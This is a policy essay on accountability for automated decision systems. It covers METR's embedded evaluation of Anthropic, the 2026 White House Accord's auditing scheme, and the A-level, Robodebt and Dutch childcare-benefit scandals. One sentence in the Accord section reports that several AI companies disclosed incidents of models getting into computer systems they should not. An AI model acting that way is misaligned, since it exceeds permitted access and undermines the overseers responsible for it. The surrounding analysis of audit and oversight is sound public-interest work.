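In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's, which goes further than customer access. METR would publish its results. Anthropic argued that it couldn't show the public everything because some information would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders with deep access would report their conclusions instead.

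The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was willing to disagree publicly with its host, which is a modest point in its favor.

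The public couldn't see much of the evidence, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely. It could also say that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. So readers know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to take the conclusions on trust.

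*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what this kind of access can reveal. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were consistent with the numbers, but the public one sounded much more certain.

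SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, that its people are too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, shares her worry but also tells Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give auditors that access without them becoming friends with the employees.

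Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike METR, these supervisors work for the state, and the banks can't remove them. METR's published disagreement shows that it can be candid, but not that anyone has to act on its findings.

Secrets can also be protected without leaving the company to decide what to cut from a report. In many countries, a few legislators can read classified intelligence and question the agencies about it in private. A similar committee could read METR's full report and tell the public whether the cuts made the public version misleading. Its members would need technical advisers, but unlike anyone at METR or Anthropic, they would answer to voters.

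### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

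Reuters reports, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are also to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the board committee's meeting by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

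On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the audit standards, which it writes itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could honour it with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about what the accord leaves out. Presumably, an evaluator who had helped to design a company's controls could still audit them.

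The audits will cover whether a company's controls work, including those against cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They will also cover whether models get into computer systems they shouldn't, which is a serious risk, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents. The audits won't cover whether the company has chosen a good objective. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task as assessing whether systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a chatbot works as intended even if its designers intended it to keep lonely people talking for as many hours as possible.

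The four layers also don't include publication or a penalty. The auditor reports to the company's board, which could ignore her, and citizens might never learn that she had found anything.

A shared testing body might close some of these gaps. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under a government regulator. It could set one standard for every company, but it would have to choose evaluators whom people trust, and people already disagree about who those are. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective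 altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. People who have studied those risks for years are the most likely to have both the skills to test for them and ties to the movement.

### Helping the public or standing in for it

The case for expert checkers is that without them the public has only the developer's word to rely on. Very few citizens could have worked out that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, but once METR had reported it, anyone could ask the company why it disagreed. Christiano's alarm bells depend on organisations like METR.

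The opposing view is that checkers gradually take over decisions that belong to citizens. Pamuk's worry about experts who choose what to explain also applies to auditors, who must decide how large a disparity or risk is worth reporting. An audit can also make a bad objective, such as the hospital software's, look respectable. A voluntary audit may weaken demand for a law. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as though nothing more needed to be done. The Straits Times cites a poll from the same month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

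Which view is right depends mostly on who sets the standard and who can act on the result. Suppose a minister decides that the welfare agency may wrongly flag at most six people for each extra fraud it catches. A public audit office then measures the real number, publishes it and sends it to parliament. The auditors supply a fact that citizens couldn't have found, and the minister still has to defend the limit. Under the accord, the company sets the standard, hires the auditor, receives the report and chooses the remedy. This is better than no audit and may well make the company's models safer, but it is quality control rather than accountability in Bovens's sense, because no outside forum can demand an answer.

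Legislators can also test a checker whose methods they don't understand. They can pay a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Or they can have someone plant faults in a system, as Marks and colleagues did, and see how many the auditor finds. If ten faults are planted, an auditor who usually catches only half of such faults would find nine or more about once in a hundred tests, so finding nine is good evidence that she usually catches more than half. But the test only provides evidence about faults like the planted ones, which are limited to those somebody thought of.

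## Contesting an objective after harm

Faults that no auditor thought to plant as a test usually come to light when they hurt someone. Each person affected then needs their own case corrected, and someone has to stop the system from harming others in the same way. English school leavers achieved both within four days in August 2020, but it took years for Australians and Dutch parents whose governments had wrongly told them to repay benefits.

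### England's calculated grades

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of covid-19 and cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that decide most university places in England. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to produce calculated grades instead. His department wanted the spread of grades to be similar to earlier years. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and Ofqual's algorithm combined the ranking with the school's past results. A brilliant student was therefore unlikely to get the top grade if nobody at their school had earned it recently.

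Williamson and Ofqual later gave different accounts of the decision to replace exams with calculated grades. According to Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020), Williamson told parliament that the government had cancelled exams only after serious discussions, in particular with Ofqual. In evidence printed in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that Ofqual had advised holding exams with social distancing or, failing that, delaying them. He said that calculated grades were its third choice and that Williamson had announced them without consulting it again. But Taylor agreed that Ofqual had made the decisions about the algorithm. This is roughly the division of labour that Christiano recommends, in which an elected politician chooses the aim and experts choose the means, and MPs could at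 least tell whom to question about each.

To explain what went wrong, Taylor gave the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly in the exam and get a B. Nobody had sat an exam, but the algorithm still had to give about 200 of them a B to keep the usual spread of grades. This was sound as a forecast for the group, but all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A students.

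Ofqual knew about some of the problems beforehand, including the difficulty with strong students at weak schools, which it planned to handle through appeals. An MP on the Education Committee said Ofqual had put these students at about 0.2% of young people. The committee's *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) warned of inaccuracy and bias against disadvantaged students on 11 July, a month before the results. Halfon (2020), the committee's chair, repeated the warning on 12 August, the day before the results. By then Scotland had abandoned its adjusted grades. The government responded to Scotland's decision by promising appeals based on mock exams, but it kept the algorithm.

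On 13 August almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Pamuk notes that good students at large state schools had their grades cut the most. Private schools often had classes too small for the statistics to work, so their teachers' grades counted for more.

Ofqual still thought the results were fair, because the gaps between social groups were much the same as in earlier years. Its critics compared the results with the teachers' grades and found that, at grade C and above, the algorithm had lowered the results of poorer students by 10.4% and those of richer students by 8.3%. Both claims can be true. Students were angry about the second comparison, since a teacher who knew them had thought they deserved better.

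The policy collapsed over one weekend. On Saturday afternoon Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals, which it believed Williamson's office had approved. Williamson telephoned that evening to object, and Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock and took the rules down. By Sunday evening the board had decided to use only the teachers' grades, and on Monday the government announced the change. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's most senior civil servant lost his job, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. The students had overturned the objective itself, because the teachers' grades were far higher than those of a normal year. Not everyone gained from the change, and one MP on the committee said he now had more complaints about the reversal than about the original grades.

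### Australia's averaged incomes

Australian law bases unemployment and similar benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with the yearly totals that employers sent to the tax office, and its staff had investigated the biggest differences. In 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it began using the employers' totals to raise debts without that investigation. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, treated the result as her income in each one, and calculated a debt. The government wanted to recover overpaid benefits, and it expected the budget package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

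In a simplified example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully declares no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the software averages to $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department demands $2,600 plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Anyone who has had irregular work could see that the mistake is in the averaging.

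The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a paper that mentioned the need for new legislation. By early March a draft for the cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. The cabinet therefore approved a way of saving money without seeing that it relied on averaging, the choice that mattered most to recipients.

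The public warnings came after September 2016, when the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. Newspapers and social media carried many of their stories, including one about a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents charities and community services, wrote to the minister in December 2016 and explained why averaging gave wrong results. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who didn't deserve it, and the scheme ran for almost three more years.

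Two court cases ended income averaging in November 2019, and the government later promised to refund or cancel the debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the last settlement, put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that.

Few individuals faced consequences. The royal commission referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four (NACC, 2026). One had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the ombudsman. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions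 could not be used in a criminal court. The government had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

### Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents can get a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax office pays it in advance and checks later whether they paid their own share. For years it interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and a family can prove that it paid only €1,700 of its €2,000 share. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit by €250, but in such cases the tax office demanded the whole €10,000 back.

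Parliament had passed the law and wanted officials to be strict, especially after news reports in 2013 that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits. The objective of recovering money from fraudsters therefore had broad political support. The tax office set up a team that investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the families who used them, a method that also treated parents with a missing receipt as fraudsters.

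In 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the tax office had treated more than 200 families unfairly and should compensate them. A lawyer inside the tax office gave similar advice that year, but her superiors did not follow it. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pressing their case, as did the MPs Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, which it had upheld for years.

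A 2020 parliamentary inquiry concluded, as the Dutch cabinet later recalled, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority found that the tax office had processed applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way and fined it €2.75 million, though the money stayed within the state.

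A second inquiry covered a longer period and also criticized lawmakers. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), a report by the lower house of parliament, traces much of the misery to wrong choices in designing, introducing, applying and amending laws. The broadcaster EO reported that the investigators concluded the house itself had failed. In a speech on receiving the report (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the speaker said that nobody had acted on the warning signs and that fighting the system had been practically hopeless from the start.

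### Why grades took days and benefits took years

| System | Harm began | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English A-level grades | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months |
| Dutch group investigations with full repayment | 2013 | October 2019 | About 6 years |

The starting dates are open to argument, but no reasonable choice of dates would change the order. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits, dates the first Robodebt pilot to early 2015, while the fully automated version began in September 2016. The Dutch repayment rule was older than the group investigations.

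One likely reason for the difference is that the English students got their grades on the same morning, so they could compare results within hours and protest together that weekend. Australian benefit recipients got letters at different times and often assumed that the mistake was their own. But tens of thousands of those letters went out around the end of 2016, and the government did not give in despite weeks of press coverage, which suggests that bad news on a large scale may be necessary but is not enough.

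Political standing probably mattered more. Students awaiting university places had parents in every constituency, and nobody thought the students had done anything wrong. Before Robodebt began, Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Ministers could answer each complaint by talking about cheats, although the royal commission later heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule. Dutch parents faced the same suspicion, and many of them came from immigrant families.

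The students could also compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and newspapers could show how private schools had done. An Australian debt notice didn't show how the department had reached the figure, so even a recipient who suspected a mistake had nothing to check it against.

Robodebt also put the burden of proof on recipients, whereas the Australian department had previously asked employers for details before raising a debt. Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Dutch parents likewise had to produce proof of every payment. English students formally had to appeal through their schools, so the burden was partly on them too. But Ofqual had no exam papers to show them, and the government had to defend every grade at once while universities were filling their places.

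These conclusions are inferences from three cases, and other explanations also fit. Giving students higher grades cost the treasury little, while ending Robodebt meant giving up savings already in the budget and refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. Australian officials also had unfavourable legal advice to hide. And these three cases are known because people eventually won, so the table would miss a system whose victims never found each other.

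None of the three depended on modern machine learning. Ofqual used a statistical formula, Robodebt used simple division that most people could check, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule came from a reading of the law. The Dutch tax office did have a model that learned from past cases which applications to check, but parents would have faced the same ruinous demands without it. So technical opacity can't explain why the benefits systems lasted so long, and officials' refusal to explain a simple calculation was enough to keep them going.

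Some of this would be harder with a machine-learning system. The Council of Social Service could identify the error in Robodebt because it lay in a single step, but the errors of a model with thousands of learned weights may not be traceable to one step. Critics would then have to rely on patterns across many cases, which individual victims can't see. The three cases are therefore a fairly easy test of whether people can contest an objective, and two governments still failed it for years.

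### What each channel could do

People used several channels at once, so it is difficult to say what any one of them achieved. This is a rough comparison:

| Channel | What its users had to understand | Effect on the objective or method | Effect for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | What the law required | Ended averaging; relaxed the Dutch rule after upholding it for years | Large settlements in Australia |
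| Ombudsmen | Whether officials' accounts were true | None in Australia; an early warning in the Netherlands | Little at the time |
| Auditors and data regulators | How officials selected people and used their data | Not decisive in any of the three | A Dutch fine that went to the state |
| Journalists | Victims' stories and official documents | Added pressure in all three | Made scattered cases visible |
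| Inquiries | Who knew what, and when | An ignored warning in England; mostly too late elsewhere | Evidence that led to more compensation |
| Elections | Which party promised to act | None directly | Brought about Australia's royal commission |

The English students mostly relied on protest and the press, and the formal channels had little time to matter.

Robodebt shows how an agency can lose individual appeals and keep using the method that was challenged. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members cancelled debts because an average didn't prove what a person had earned. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everybody else's income. It didn't appeal the decisions, although an appeal would have settled the question at a higher level. The tribunal's first-level decisions weren't published, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't use them.

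The department tried something similar in the first of the two court cases that ended the scheme. A woman named Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, and instead of defending averaging, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But the case also led it to seek advice from the solicitor-general, who said in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. The judges needed to understand benefits law and the fact that people's earnings vary, but they did not need to understand the software.

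Australia's ombudsman had the powers he needed when he investigated in 2017, and he asked the right question, which was whether averaging was legal. Senior officials gave him an explanation that the royal commission later found to be untrue. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that his office had drafted a passage about legality and left it out. His report concluded that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers used that report to dismiss critics for two years. The commission judged that the investigation had done "more harm than good". People had raised the alarm, as fire-alarm oversight requires, and a forum had responded, but it believed the agency. More technical knowledge would hardly have helped the ombudsman, because the flaw was elementary and what he lacked was truthful officials and the nerve to publish his doubts.

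*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that deciding who is to blame for harm from an AI system takes different information from deciding who must pay for it, and that answering one question does not settle the other. In Australia's Robodebt case, for example, the government agreed to pay $112 million in a first settlement before anyone outside government knew what officials had known. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents, which gave recipients grounds for a stronger claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million.

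According to SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share that sum, an average of $3,800 before deductions. Many will take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750. Those who ask for an individual assessment can get more, but Services Australia expects their payments to start only in mid-2028, almost nine years after averaging ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Taxpayers, including the people the scheme harmed, will pay for all of it.

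Elections helped less than one might hope, because a vote covers too many subjects for voters to tell a government what to do about one benefit rule. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and won the election of May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* points out that the Labor opposition promised a royal commission and won in 2022. By then income averaging had long since ended, and Labor probably won mostly for other reasons. Still, the new government had no reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, and without the change of government the documents might have stayed hidden. Two months after the Dutch government resigned over the scandal, voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest, and he stayed in office.

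England had the clearest warning from elected politicians and the least excuse for missing it. That November the Education Committee published Halfon's complaint that Ofqual had buried "its head in the sand" and his demand that everybody know who was accountable. He thought there was a case for an independent regulator or for ministerial control, but not for something in between. That is a fair criticism of what happened on the Saturday night when a minister telephoned Ofqual, an independent regulator, about its website.

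The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the best of them close specific gaps in this history. It recommended that proposals to cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that the tribunal hearing welfare appeals publish its important decisions, that officials have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, and that outside experts be able to examine the rules that automated systems apply. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. NACC reports that the government has implemented the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the ombudsman. Publishing tribunal decisions may be the most worthwhile change, because it lets one person's victory help the next without anyone having to trust the department.

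### Whom people blame

Experimental evidence suggests that officials mostly cannot shift public blame onto a computer. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, which compared discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a human official. Respondents held the public body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated. The Dutch may be unusually alert to algorithmic discrimination after the benefits scandal, so the result might be weaker elsewhere.

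American evidence points the same way, though. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two experiments, on three representative samples, to test whether people blame a judge more for departing from an algorithm's advice. They found no support for the expected shifts in blame, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm.

Officials may still act as if blame did shift. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the recommendation. If so, telling them the survey results might make them more willing to use their own judgement.

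In the Dutch experiment, people also held the public body more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Government bodies designed the systems in all three scandals, so it was fairly obvious whom to blame. An agency that buys its fraud software could make the same wrongful accusations and be held less responsible. That gives agencies a political reason to buy software, in addition to the practical ones, and makes responsibility easiest to avoid where the chain of delegation is longest.

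These experiments measure whom respondents blame in cases that the researchers have clearly described to them. A real claimant's willingness to blame the minister is of little use if she thinks she lost her own payslip.

### Challenging an AI system in court

"Catch and Revoke", the US State Department's programme for searching foreign students' social media, does use AI, and the students had even less information than Robodebt's recipients. The department gave them no evidence. Pamuk recounts that it first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. A student in that position can't tell which post caused the decision or whether the software misread it.

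Others challenged the aim in court. Associations of academics sued over the government's wider policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and scholars for pro-Palestinian views. After a trial in Boston, the federal judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the constitutional protection of free speech. Because the case concerned the policy rather than the software, he could rule without learning how any program assessed what people wrote. In October 2025 three American unions sued over the monitoring of social media, arguing that it had frightened their members into silence. Foreign students can't vote, but these organisations have members who can, as well as the money to hire lawyers.

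Contesting a system's objective suits people who don't understand how the system works, but it leaves the error rate unexamined. A judge who finds the objective unlawful doesn't need to ask how many visas the department revoked by mistake. If a higher court accepted the objective, that would become the main question, and many of the students who could help answer it would already have left the country.
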